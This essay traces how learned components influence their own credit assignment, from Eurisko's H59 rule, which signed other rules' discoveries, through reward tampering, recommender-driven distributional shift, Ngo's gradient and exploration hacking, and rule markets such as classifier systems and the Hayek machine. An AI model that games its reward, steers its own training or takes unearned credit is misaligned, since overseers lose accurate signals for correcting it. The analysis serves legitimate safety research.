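# Learned components that control their own credit assignment, from Eurisko to learned optimizers

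## What it means for a learned component to influence its own credit

Credit assignment is the process that determines which parts of a learning system to strengthen and which to weaken after the system produces a result. These parts are learned components, which include rules, weights, judges, update rules and anything else that learning can create or change. In many systems, a component can affect the credit it receives, which is called self-influenced credit. Much of this influence is harmless. The harmful kind is credit hijacking, in which a component acts on the process that assigns credit and thereby gains reinforcement it did not earn.

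### One reward, several contributors

Suppose a chess program chooses its moves with three rules. Rule A opens a file for the rook, rule B offers an exchange of pieces, and rule C finds the mate. The program wins and receives a single reward of +1. One simple scheme gives each rule a third of the credit. Another gives all of it to rule C, which acted last. If rule B's exchange was a blunder that the opponent failed to exploit, both schemes assign credit incorrectly, and the error can't be detected from the reward alone.

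Chess is the standard example of the credit assignment problem because, as *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out, the reward comes only at the end of the game and the final move cannot deserve all of it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes Marvin Minsky's 1961 description of the problem: "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". The survey separates credit over time (which decision in a sequence mattered) from credit over structure (which parameter of the network mattered). *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, treats the structural question as more useful because learning ultimately consists of changing parameters.

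The same problem arises with blame. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a taqueria where Colette heats the tortillas, Remy adds the meat and Alfredo wraps the burrito. The meat is bad, so customers fall ill and leave angry reviews. Only Remy's decision should change. Spreading the blame evenly would also weaken Colette's and Alfredo's skills, which the restaurant still needs for making quesadillas.

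Chang and colleagues split learning into two steps, and their notation helps to locate where a component could interfere. Write *f* for the components and *x* for the record of a run, with its states, actions and rewards. A credit mechanism Π turns these into a list of corrections δ, and an update rule applies the corrections:

$$\Pi(x, f) \to \delta, \qquad \mathrm{UPDATE}(f, \delta) \to f'$$

For the chess program, the lazy scheme gives δ = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A well-informed one might give (0.7, −0.4, 0.7).

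In gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, Π uses calculus. A loss *L* measures how wrong the output was. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers from the output to compute, for every weight *w*, how much *L* would change if *w* changed slightly. The simplest update then subtracts a small multiple of that quantity from *w*: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. Optimizers such as Adam use more elaborate updates.

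Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the right action, only a reward for what happened. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug, which earns positive reward for bringing the mug nearer the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The policy is the part that chooses the actions. *The Credit Assignment Problem* (Demski, 2019) explains that some methods credit every action that came before a reward and rely on repetition to cancel the noise.

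When a reward is too hard to write down as a formula, developers can train a second model on human feedback and use its outputs as the reward. This second model is a learned judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes one kind, the reward model.

Learning can also happen at two levels. An inner loop trains a learner, and an outer loop adjusts or selects how learners learn, based on the inner loops' results. Population-based training, a simple case, runs many learners in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, then randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. A weight inside such a learner receives credit both through the gradient that adjusts it and through the survival of the learner that contains it.

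### Three routes

A component can write to the credit record, which in the notation above means falsifying *x*. In Eurisko, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, a learned rule called H59 added its own name to the credits for other rules' successful conjectures. Leike and colleagues list more modern examples of such targets, including the machine register that holds the reward signal.

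The component can instead keep the record truthful but change the recorded behaviour, data or conditions from which Π computes credit. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender that earns credit for predicting clicks accurately. It can raise its accuracy by predicting better or by showing articles that drive away the users whose clicks are hard to predict, and the log and the accuracy score are correct in either case.

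The component can also be the judge or the update rule itself, in place of Π or UPDATE. Demski discusses a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which the policy controls when the system evaluates it. At each evaluation, the system compares the policy's average reward with the lifetime average and undoes recent changes if the comparison is unfavourable. The policy therefore influences the test that decides whether it is kept. Schmidhuber intended this, so that the system could learn how long a fair trial should last.

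The routes need different defences. Locking the memory that holds the record would have stopped H59 but would not affect the recommender, which never touches that memory. The third route has no obvious place for a lock, because the judge and the component it judges are both learned. The routes can also combine. An agent that sways the people who supply feedback changes the data (the second route) and, through the data, the judge that learns from it.

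### Hijacking and its neighbours

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what the objective was meant to measure. Dharna and colleagues' robot would be reward hacking if its reward depended on visible clutter and it learned to push things under the table. The fault would be in the objective, and credit assignment may have worked perfectly. Hiding the clutter did cause the reward, so strengthening that behaviour was correct given that objective.

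Hijacking can occur even when the objective has no fault. Suppose three chess rules legitimately earn 9 points together, and a fourth rule that contributed nothing adds its name to the record. An even split now gives each of the four rules 2.25 points, whereas the original three would have received 3 each. The total is still 9, so anyone who watches only the program's score will see nothing wrong, at least until the idle rule becomes strong enough to crowd out useful ones.

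Reward hacking and credit hijacking overlap in what the literature calls reward tampering. Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) covers only reward tampering, including tampering with the feedback that trains a learned reward function. An agent that tampers in this way hacks its reward and hijacks its credit at once. But the paper treats the agent as a single decision-maker facing an outside reward process, so its analysis doesn't cover one part of a learner taking credit from another part, as H59 did.

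Instability can look similar from a distance. Many reinforcement learners train a network to predict future reward and use the network's own predictions as part of the training target, a practice called bootstrapping. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes such a network as "chasing its own tail". A two-state example shows how badly this can go. Let the network value the first state at *w* and the second at 2*w*, let the first always lead to the second, and let every reward be zero, so that the right answer is *w* = 0. If training only ever updates the first state, with step size α and discount factor γ, each update gives

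$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma w - w) = w\,[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)]$$

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bracket equals 1.08. Starting from *w* = 1, a hundred updates bring the estimate to about 2,200. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the usual explanation, the "deadly triad" of bootstrapping, function approximation and learning from data from a different policy. The network influences its own credit here, but no component benefits, and the estimates become useless.

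Many components influence their own credit harmlessly. Every reinforcement learning policy shapes the data it learns from, because its actions determine what happens next. Krueger and colleagues call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs auto-induced distributional shift, and they say it is neither good nor bad in itself. A working collision-warning system changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts, as its designers intended. Krueger and colleagues judge such a change by whether it serves the goal behind the metric. Hijacking also depends on whether some component ends up stronger than its contribution warrants *because of* its effect on the process.

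### Selection is enough

Hijacking can happen without any component planning it. In a population of twenty recommenders under population-based training, one might by chance have weights that lead it to show articles that annoy the hard-to-predict users. Those users leave, its accuracy rises, and the outer loop copies its weights over those of a weaker recommender. After the next interval, four recommenders may have these weights. None of the recommenders needs to represent users leaving or the outer loop. As Krueger and colleagues note, population-based training acts on parameters directly, so it can select for whatever parameters produce the shift in users.

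Biology has a well-documented parallel in meiotic drive, where a gene causes more than the expected half of an organism's eggs or sperm to carry it, sometimes harming the organism. Elmore (2025), in *Genes did misalignment first*, compares this with gradient hacking, the hypothesis that a trained model could steer the updates gradient descent makes to it. Elmore labels the comparison as speculation, but meiotic drive does show that something without a mind can benefit from biasing its own transmission.

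If intention is the wrong thing to look for, we need another way to tell when a learner is at risk. Krueger and colleagues supply three terms. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour at a rate above chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour.

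The recommender has an incentive to drive users away whenever some users are easier to predict than others. If it optimizes only the current prediction, it may never learn to act on this incentive, because the benefit arrives later, and the incentive stays hidden. An outer loop that compares recommenders after many predictions can reveal the incentive, but the learner may still not act on it, perhaps because working out which articles repel which users is too hard.

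These distinctions matter for interpreting negative results. A system may behave well because it has no bad incentive, because the training method hides the incentive, or because the learner is too weak to act on an incentive that has been revealed. If the incentive is hidden, a seemingly harmless change to the training method can bring out the bad behaviour, even if the metric stays the same. If the learner is too weak, a larger model might show the behaviour.

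### Ngo's vocabulary

Some related terms do assume something like deliberate planning by the model. Ngo (2022), in *Gradient hacking*, describes a model that has knowledge about its possible training trajectories that the training algorithm does not use when choosing updates, and that uses this knowledge to influence its training over the medium term. Ngo first called this gradient hacking and later renamed it credit hacking, keeping "gradient hacking" for the sub-case that exploits gradient descent itself. For instance, at a point where the loss surface slopes down in several directions, a model might choose the output that pushes the next update in the direction it prefers.

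The other main sub-case is exploration hacking, which exploits credit assignment in reinforcement learning. A policy might avoid a sequence of actions that it predicts would earn high reward, so that training never reinforces them. It might also identify which of its actions earned a reward when the algorithm cannot, and shift the credit by taking actions earlier or later. Ngo allows for other kinds, such as several agents coordinating which of them will collect the reward in each episode.

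Credit hacking in this sense does not cover the same cases as credit hijacking. H59 hijacked credit, but this was not credit hacking, because H59 had no information about any training trajectory. Ngo treats a policy that avoids a rewarding action as a central example of credit hacking, though such a policy gains no unearned reinforcement and so hijacks nothing. Ngo also doubts that credit hacking is a natural category. Suppose a model has learned to obey people and so never seizes its datacenter, even though it predicts that doing so would bring high reward. It meets the definition, but most observers would just call it obedient. Researchers disagree about whether gradient hacking proper could work at all.

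### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on self-influenced credit is varied, starting with a single incident in one program. Medical researchers have thought harder than computer scientists about the value of such incidents. Nissen and Wynn (2014), in *The clinical case report*, count detecting novelties and generating hypotheses among the main merits of case reports. Santifort, Gutierrez-Quintana and colleagues (2025), writing about veterinary neurology in *The value of case reports*, agree but add that one case cannot settle what caused the outcome or how common it is, and that authors tend to write up striking cases. A case report can still establish that something is possible.

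Proofs are best at showing that an agent has no reason to tamper. Everitt and colleagues draw a system as a diagram of causal arrows. Their agent can gain by influencing a quantity only if that quantity lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. Without such a path, the agent has no reason to tamper with the quantity, however capable it becomes, but this guarantee does not apply to a real machine that contains an influence the diagram omits. A path shows only that the agent may have a reason to tamper, since each arrow marks a possible dependence that may not actually exist.

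A toy experiment can isolate a cause. Krueger and colleagues built environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it, which rules out a weak learner as the explanation when it doesn't. They could then compare training with and without an outer loop. They also state that they built the self-caused shift into their simulated news service. Such results are evidence about what an outer loop does when there is an opportunity to cause such a shift, but not about how often real services offer one.

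The answer matters most in large systems, which are also the hardest to interpret. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour and mostly left out staged tests, so most of the behaviour arose while researchers were trying to do something else. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites reports of models exploiting flaws in their coding environments during training. Yet Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), and found none whose results carried over to real deployment with high confidence. They rated the evidence for reward hacking, including direct tampering with rewards, "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence and not a probability. Hijacking is harder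 still to identify, because a rising score looks the same whether the system improved, gamed its objective or corrupted its own credit. An observer can tell these apart only with a record of which component received how much credit and why, which accounts of large training runs seldom include.

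## Eurisko: a rule that signed other rules' discoveries

Eurisko was Douglas Lenat's second program for making discoveries. His first, AM (for Automated Mathematician), started from set theory and formed new concepts by altering old ones, and so reached arithmetic and the prime numbers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which draws on interviews with Lenat, reports that the share of good concepts later fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10. Lenat blamed the program's heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search, because he had written them for sets and they guided it poorly when it worked on numbers. So he built Eurisko to discover heuristics as well as concepts, which meant the program had to rate, alter and replace the same rules that ran it.

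### Worth, creators and the agenda

Lenat's *EURISKO* describes a program that stores its knowledge in units, which are named records with labelled slots. The unit EnergyGun, for example, describes a weapon in the spaceship game Traveller. Two of its slots hold ratings from 0 to 1000. Worth rates the gun as a weapon, and it fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns. MyWorth rates how useful the record has been to the program, and it fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little. Another slot, MyCreator, records who typed the unit in or which heuristic made it. Lenat kept such details so the program could look for patterns in them, such as regularities in everything one new heuristic had attempted.

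Eurisko works from an agenda, a list of tasks, each with a priority and the reasons for it. It picks a task, runs the relevant heuristics, and then reviews how long they took and what new units they created. It uses a heuristic's worth as one criterion for deciding which to run first, so gaining credit also gives a heuristic more influence.

The heuristics are units too. Lenat originally stored each one as two large blocks of code, an IF and a THEN, and random changes to these blocks nearly always produced rubbish. Over several years he split the blocks into many specialized slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then often produced a working heuristic that behaved differently. This made learning new heuristics practical, but it presumably also made random changes more likely to produce working rules that did things Lenat had not wanted.

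### Credit code within reach of random edits

Lenat's surviving logs show how close the credit records were to the parts that the program edited. Lenat (1981) logged a run on 20 March in which tasks carry tags such as "CreditTo H7", naming the heuristic to credit. The heuristic's own code writes the tag. Heuristic H1, for instance, proposes looking for more specialized versions of actions that only sometimes work. One of its slots contains the instruction to put a task on the agenda and mark it "CreditTo H1". Another slot sets the Worth of each conjecture H1 makes, using H1's own Worth as an input.

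During the run, Eurisko made altered copies of H1 by choosing slots at random and changing something inside them. In one copy it replaced the name H1 with H1-2 in the formula for a conjecture's Worth, so the result now depended on a different unit's rating. Four days later, in a run that Lenat (1981) also logged, the program made a copy of H1 with a Worth of 535 instead of 711. In both runs it also made altered copies of the unit that defines Worth. A similar swap of names inside a credit tag would have sent credit to the wrong rule, which makes a case like H59 believable but doesn't prove it occurred.

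The program's control structure, the code that chooses tasks and runs rules, was in the same editable store. Lenat put it there so that Eurisko could improve it, but he reports that this "always resulted in bugs". About half of Eurisko's functions had units describing them. The program sped up some of its other code by replacing one equality test with a faster one, but most such substitutions introduced errors. It also learned to identify atoms, the basic symbols of the Lisp language, and could then wreck its working environment by overwriting their internal data. Lenat found this hard to prevent once the program could do it.

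### H59

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko made. Its Worth quickly reached 999, almost the maximum. Lenat examined it with some excitement but at first could not see what it did so well. He monitored it and eventually found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This credit for other rules' work raised its Worth.

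H59 signed only conjectures that already had a high rating. If it had signed every conjecture, it would also have been credited with the bad ones, and that record could count against a rule. In Lenat's log of 20 March, one heuristic looks up the units credited with creating new units and deletes those that have a Worth of 175 or less and whose results have all led nowhere.

Lenat's paper gives no formula for how a heuristic's Worth changes, so the numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that a working rule and an idle rule both start with a Worth of 500. The working rule makes all the conjectures, which alternate between good and bad. A good conjecture moves the Worth of each rule on its list of discoverers a tenth of the way to 1000, and a bad one cuts each listed rule's Worth by a tenth. The idle rule makes no conjectures but adds itself to the list of discoverers for every good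 one.

| Conjectures made | Worth of the working rule | Worth of the idle rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 495 | 550 |
| 4 | 491 | 595 |
| 20 | 477 | 826 |
| 118 | 474 | 999 |

The working rule makes every discovery, but its Worth ends slightly lower than it began. The idle rule now ranks above it wherever Worth decides the order. The working rule's ratings would have been the same without the idle rule, so its score doesn't show that the idle rule took credit for its discoveries. If credit were conserved, as in some markets of rules, the idle rule's gain would at least have appeared as another rule's loss.

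H59's extraordinary score made Lenat curious enough to watch it. A rule that added its name to fewer of the other rules' discoveries, and whose score stayed around 700, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

In what Lenat calls "a daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko also produced the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that the program should eliminate them. This rule was machine-made too, so it applied to itself, and by luck the program deleted it among the first. Like H59, it affected its own standing, but it did so by getting itself deleted, so it hijacked nothing. If Eurisko had gone through the heuristics in a different order, it could have lost most of what it had learned before deleting this rule. A variant that exempted itself would have survived the purge, and nothing Lenat describes would have kept such a variant from arising.

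### How far to trust the account

The only firsthand account of H59 is Lenat's. His paper gives it a single paragraph, with no date, no code for the rule and no record of the run. In that account, the rule put its name on conjectures as the program made them. In Johnson's article, a year later, it searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in their MyCreator slots. The cheat is essentially the same, but Johnson had interviewed Lenat, so his article does not independently confirm the story.

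In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's published account of AM, his earlier program, did not match how it actually worked. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, a later blog post, attributes some of the criticism to misunderstandings, because Lenat had described AM in informal pseudocode. Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* with an explanation centered on how a program represents its concepts. Lenat had conceded part of this in 1983. AM had been altering short pieces of Lisp, which often happen to express useful mathematics, so its success looked to him "much more like a fluke".

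The Traveller tournaments also leave some doubt about how much the program did alone. Fleets designed with Eurisko won the American championship in 1981 and 1982. But Lenat reviewed the results after every twelve hours or so of machine time, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win. Accounts of the second victory also differ. Malcolm Gladwell wrote in a 2009 *New Yorker* article that the fleet destroyed its own damaged ships. Lenat's paper describes a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships and gives a key role to a ship with almost no defence.

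These doubts mostly concern how much the two programs discovered without help. They count for less against the account of H59, which describes a fault Lenat had to repair rather than an achievement he claimed. Still, Lenat may have chosen to tell the story because it is striking.

For forty years, outsiders could not check claims about Eurisko against its code, because Lenat kept the code private and later said that he had no copy. A forum post, *lets reimplement eurisko*, found almost no follow-up work, apart from a disputed claim by Ken Haase to have improved on the program. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, a search for some old file names turned up the code for both AM and Eurisko in SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes the discovery and explains that a password had protected the files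 during Lenat's lifetime. A programmer known as seveno4 has since run Eurisko on a modern revival of its original Lisp system, and gives instructions for doing so in *EURISKO*.

So anyone can now check what Eurisko's rules could edit. It is harder to find out whether H59 existed, and neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports having found it. It doesn't appear in the first 118 tasks of the run of 20 March 1981 or the first 69 of the run of 24 March. The plainly numbered heuristics in those tasks go up only to H12, while the units that Lenat added by hand for Traveller, some of them in June 1981, include H61 to H63. If he numbered heuristics in order, H59 dates from roughly that spring, and logs from those months would be the ones to check. However, H59's name doesn't match those of the machine-made rules in both logs, which are named after their parents (H1-3, for example).

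A new run that produced a rule like H59 would be better evidence than the anecdote, because other people could inspect the rule and repeat the run. Failing to produce one would be only weak evidence against the anecdote, because Eurisko chose many of its edits at random and Lenat's interventions also shaped what survived.

### The protected layer

Lenat writes that this kind of cheating was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. His solution was a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. He does not say what it contained.

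Locking the code would not have been enough to stop H59. As Lenat describes it, H59 added its own name to a record, something heuristics routinely and legitimately wrote to, and left the credit-assignment procedure unchanged. To prevent this, the protected code would have had to fill in the list of discoverers itself, using its own log of which heuristic was running when a conjecture appeared, and reject any other change to the list. If Lenat's layer did this, no rule could get credit for a discovery it had played no part in.

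A rule could still gain credit without helping. If a heuristic ran during every promising task and made some trivial change, the protected code would correctly list it as a participant, and its Worth would rise along with the others'. Detecting the problem would require comparing results with and without the heuristic, which a list of participants does not allow.

The ratings can also be wrong without any tampering. On 20 March, Eurisko gave a task a priority of 824 for one stated reason. On 24 March, it listed that reason twice for the same task, and the priority was 924. Later in Lenat's second log, the program prints one conjecture six times under six different names, then rates the resulting task at 1000, the maximum. Apparently it was counting repetition as extra support. These errors are in the priority of tasks, not the Worth of rules, but they show how a heuristic could gain credit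 under a similar scheme by producing the same good idea again under new names. Lenat says that Eurisko's "new" concepts often turned out to be equivalent to old ones, and the program needed a special check to catch them. If the protected code scored duplicates as new discoveries, it would give rules unearned credit even if the record it read was accurate.

Eurisko could not edit the evaluator of its Traveller fleets, because the tournament's organizers wrote the rules, but it could exploit loopholes in them. Under those rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100 and a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so a ship still had enough crew to fight after the first hit. Lenat was happy with such loopholes because he wanted to win the game. If he had wanted advice on designing real warships,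 the same designs would have been reward hacking.

Protecting a layer also prevents the program from improving it. Lenat lost little by this, since Eurisko's changes to its own control code had only produced bugs. The loss is greater for a system that often improves when it edits itself, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025 that rewrites its own code.

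## Rule markets: classifier systems and the Hayek machine

Eurisko's H59 raised its rating by falsely putting its name on other rules' discoveries, and those rules lost nothing as a result. John Holland's classifier systems, which date from the late 1970s, treat credit as money. A rule spends some of its credit when it acts and recovers it only if a later rule or the outside world pays. Words like "bid", "pay" and "profit" here describe sums that the system's fixed code adds to or subtracts from each rule's account.

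### The bucket brigade

A classifier is a rule with a condition and an action. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, describe how Holland's version works. Messages, which are strings of 0s and 1s, sit on a shared list. A condition can also contain a "don't care" symbol, so 1_0 matches both 100 and 110. A classifier that matches a message can post one of its own, which may trigger other classifiers on the next cycle or move a robot one step. Each classifier has a strength, and one cycle runs as follows:

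1. The system compares every message with every condition.
2. Each matching classifier makes a bid based on its strength.
3. The highest bidders post their messages and pay their bids.
4. The system divides this money among the classifiers that were active on the previous cycle and set up the triggering conditions.
5. If the result is useful, an outside critic adds a reward to the strengths of the classifiers active at that moment.

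This is the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. If a classifier bids a fixed fraction α of its strength *S*, each time it acts its strength changes by

$$S \leftarrow S - \alpha S + P + R$$

where *P* is its share of the bids on the next cycle and *R* is any outside reward.

Suppose rule A always acts first and rule B second, both start with a strength of 100, α is 0.1, and B's action earns a reward of 50. On the first run, B pays 10 and receives 50, so it rises to 140. A pays 10 and receives B's 10, so it stays at 100. On the second run, B bids 14, and A rises to 104. On the third, B bids 17.6, and A rises to 111.2. A gains strength although it never receives the reward directly. The strengths stop changing when both reach 500, because each rule then bids 50 and receives 50.

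Credit moves back only one rule per run, so it takes many runs for any of the reward to reach the first rule in a long chain. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) addressed this problem. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) reports that, in practice, classifier systems rarely formed stable chains of more than a few rules.

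### Two ways to earn without helping

Holland's payment scheme was slow to assign credit, and it could also reward useless or harmful classifiers. Many classifiers can be active at once, and those active when a reward arrives usually share it. If four useful classifiers earn a reward of 100, a fifth that posts a useless message at the same time receives 20 of it. Even if its message reduces the reward to 90, the fifth classifier still receives 18, so it grows stronger as long as it bid less than that. This can happen even when the record of which classifiers were active is accurate. Baum and Durdanovic call the result a tragedy of the commons, and they name Eurisko as another system with the same weakness.

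The other loophole is that Holland's scheme did not conserve money. Kwee and colleagues warn that money could therefore appear from nothing and cause inflation. One possible source is the replacement of bankrupt classifiers, because each new one starts with some money. If a rule's action reliably leads to a state in which new classifiers bid, the rule collects their starting money, they go bankrupt, the system replaces them, and the rule collects again. Its strength then grows indefinitely without any reward from the environment.

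### Schmidhuber's PSALMs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis, which drew some of its ideas from Eurisko, described Prototypical Self-referential Associating Learning Mechanisms, or PSALMs. These also consist of agents that bid for the right to act. Their actions include building, connecting and modifying other agents, and transferring credit to them. The agents can therefore learn how to assign credit, whereas Holland fixed the method in advance. To prevent inflation, PSALMs conserve credit, so the total changes only when agents receive a reward from the world or consume credit.

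Conservation would have exposed a rule like H59, but it doesn't stop one agent from taking another's credit. Kwee and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, concede that in the third version "agents may steal money from other agents" and use it for a while in ways that don't help the system. The total stays the same even if one agent takes 50 units from another and uses them to outbid a better agent.

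The design has this weakness, but Schmidhuber did not report seeing it. His thesis contains only a few experiments, and he thought the computers of the time were too weak to make meaningful self-reference likely. In 1989 he applied conservation to neural networks in the neural bucket brigade, where the "weight substance" of the connections serves as the money.

### One owner at a time

Eric Baum named the Hayek machine after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices coordinate people better than a central planner can. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996), he aimed for a market that a new agent could enter only if it had a higher expected value than its direct competitors. Baum and Durdanovic base the machine on the rules that everything belongs to some agent, that trades are voluntary, and that whatever one agent pays goes to another.

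To put this into practice, the system auctions the whole world to one agent at a time. Each agent is a small program with its own wealth. It simulates its actions on the current state and estimates what the resulting state is worth, then bids that estimate or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder pays the previous owner and acts. It then collects any reward from the world, plus the next winner's bid. If *b* is a winning bid and *r* a reward, the owner at step *t* makes

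$$\text{profit}_t = r_t + b_{t+1} - b_t$$

Kwee and colleagues list the bids from a run in which agents copied a stack of four coloured blocks for a reward of 100. The run took eleven moves:

| Move | Winning bid | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, each | 7.78 | 7.78 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.78 | 8.07 | 0.29 |
| 4 to 9, each | 8.07 | 8.07 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.07 | 35.80 | 27.73 |
| 11 | 35.80 | 100 | 64.20 |

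The profits add up to 92.22, which is the reward minus the first bid. Every other bid is one agent's cost and another's income, so trading among themselves can't make the agents richer as a group. Baum and Durdanovic argue that a new agent can therefore profit only by increasing the reward from the world, provided that the existing agents accept only profitable trades. The agents start as random programs, which are far from meeting that condition, and the hope is that those making bad trades go broke.

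However, an agent's profit doesn't measure its contribution. Moves 4, 5, 7 and 8 dug out blocks that the stack needed, but each earned nothing because the agent that made them paid 8.07 for a state and sold the next one for the same price. Profit is only the difference between those two prices, and the market's estimate of a move's value is in the prices themselves.

These rules close the loopholes in Holland's system. A useless agent cannot share the reward, because only the current owner receives it. New agents bring no free money, because a parent pays for its child's starting wealth and takes a share of the child's profit. The agents' programs can inspect blocks, move them or declare the job finished, but they have no instruction that changes an account. Schmidhuber had wanted agents to learn the rules of payment, but in Baum and Durdanovic's system people write those rules and the agents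 cannot change them.

They did let agents learn to create other agents. Each creator's income was a share of the profits of the agents it made. After a week of computing, a system with creators did 30 to 50 percent better than a control in which the program replaced each creation with a random mutation. But the creators took so much computing time that the simpler system without them did just as well.

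### What Hayek solved

The main test was a version of Blocks World, a standard planning problem. One stack of coloured blocks serves as a template, and a matching set of blocks is spread over three other stacks. The system has to copy the template onto one of those three stacks, moving one block at a time, and then declare that it is done. The reward equals the height of the template, with nothing for a partial copy. The system often has to move blocks out of the way and back again, so it can take hundreds of moves to get any reward.

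In Baum and Durdanovic's runs, a population that began with random programs learned to copy 100-block stacks virtually every time. The best run solved almost 90 percent of the 200-block problems with three colours. A neural network trained to evaluate positions managed about eight blocks, and genetic programming, which breeds whole programs, managed four or five.

The winning population had more than a thousand agents of three recognizable kinds. Cleaners removed wrong blocks, stackers added correct ones, and closers declared the job finished. Bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the stacker that would make the most progress won the auction.

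However, Baum and Durdanovic had given the system a function, NumCorrect, that counts the correct blocks. Without it, the agents learned a rough substitute and reached about 50 blocks. When a change made the exact function easier to discover, they found it, but it ran so slowly that after a week they solved only 20-block problems consistently. An earlier version, in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999), could solve problems of any size if it was given some simple features and rewards for partial progress.

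Other puzzles were harder for Hayek. It learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and then stopped improving. Across all its runs, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in the sliding-car game Rush Hour, but never more than nine in one run.

### Breaking the rules on purpose

To test whether the property rules caused Hayek's good results, Baum and Durdanovic broke them. In one set of runs they changed only how they chose the auction's winner, using a lottery with chances in proportion to the bids. Stewart Wilson had recommended this for a simplified classifier system in 1994. The lottery violates property rights because an owner can no longer be sure of keeping the world by making the highest bid. Normally it can, and the bid costs it nothing because it pays itself. The lottery runs never solved a problem with more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

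The drop from 100 blocks to six may not be due to bad incentives alone, because a lottery also adds noise that could have ruined long solutions even if every agent's incentives had stayed sound. If the lottery picked a suitable agent 95 percent of the time, the chance of a hundred suitable picks in a row would be about 0.6 percent, and picking a closer too early would end the attempt at once.

Their tests of the money supply bear more directly on credit hijacking. Money entered from outside in several ways, some deliberate and some caused by bugs in their code. Each time, agents that collected this money grew rich and had more children, so the population quickly came to depend on it and stopped cooperating on the actual problems. Baum and Durdanovic give no figures for these runs, so we can't tell how much outside money it takes to cause this.

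The agents pay a tax on computing time, which removes money from the system. In the published code, the tax is about a millionth of a unit per instruction. When Baum and Durdanovic set it too high, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents.

### The reimplementation

For Hayek4, a later version, Baum and Durdanovic reported a set of five rules that could copy a stack of any height. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt Hayek4, found it hard to reproduce, and wrote that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art". Baum and Durdanovic had said their own system's behaviour was largely insensitive to its settings.

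Kwee and colleagues first installed the five rules by hand. The system reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems and 30 within 1,000. They then let agents have children, with mutation switched off, and progress became much slower. A new agent always bid 0.01 more than the highest existing bid, so it always won its auction, and the researchers suspected that new agents were interrupting the five good rules. When the system had to learn the rules itself, it typically got no further than stacks of five blocks.

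The entry rule exists because an agent that never wins an auction never gets tested. But a test can cost the newcomer very little and everyone else a lot. In the run tabulated above, a newcomer could pay 8.08 for a turn that otherwise cost 8.07. If it made a pointless move and the next winner paid it 8.07, it would lose 0.01, and at that rate it could waste a thousand turns for 10 units.

Baum and Durdanovic note that new agents frequently caused failures in the original system too, and they calculated their main performance score only from problems during which no new agent had entered. They could stop creating agents and keep the good population they had, but a system that must keep learning can't do that.

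The failure to learn from scratch is weaker evidence against Hayek than it looks, because Kwee and colleagues had made several changes, including to the payments and bids. They paid 100 for every solved problem regardless of its size, whereas the original paid more for taller stacks, and they added a separate method for updating bids. Either change might have contributed to the failure. Still, the result suggests that sound payment rules aren't enough to make such a market learn.

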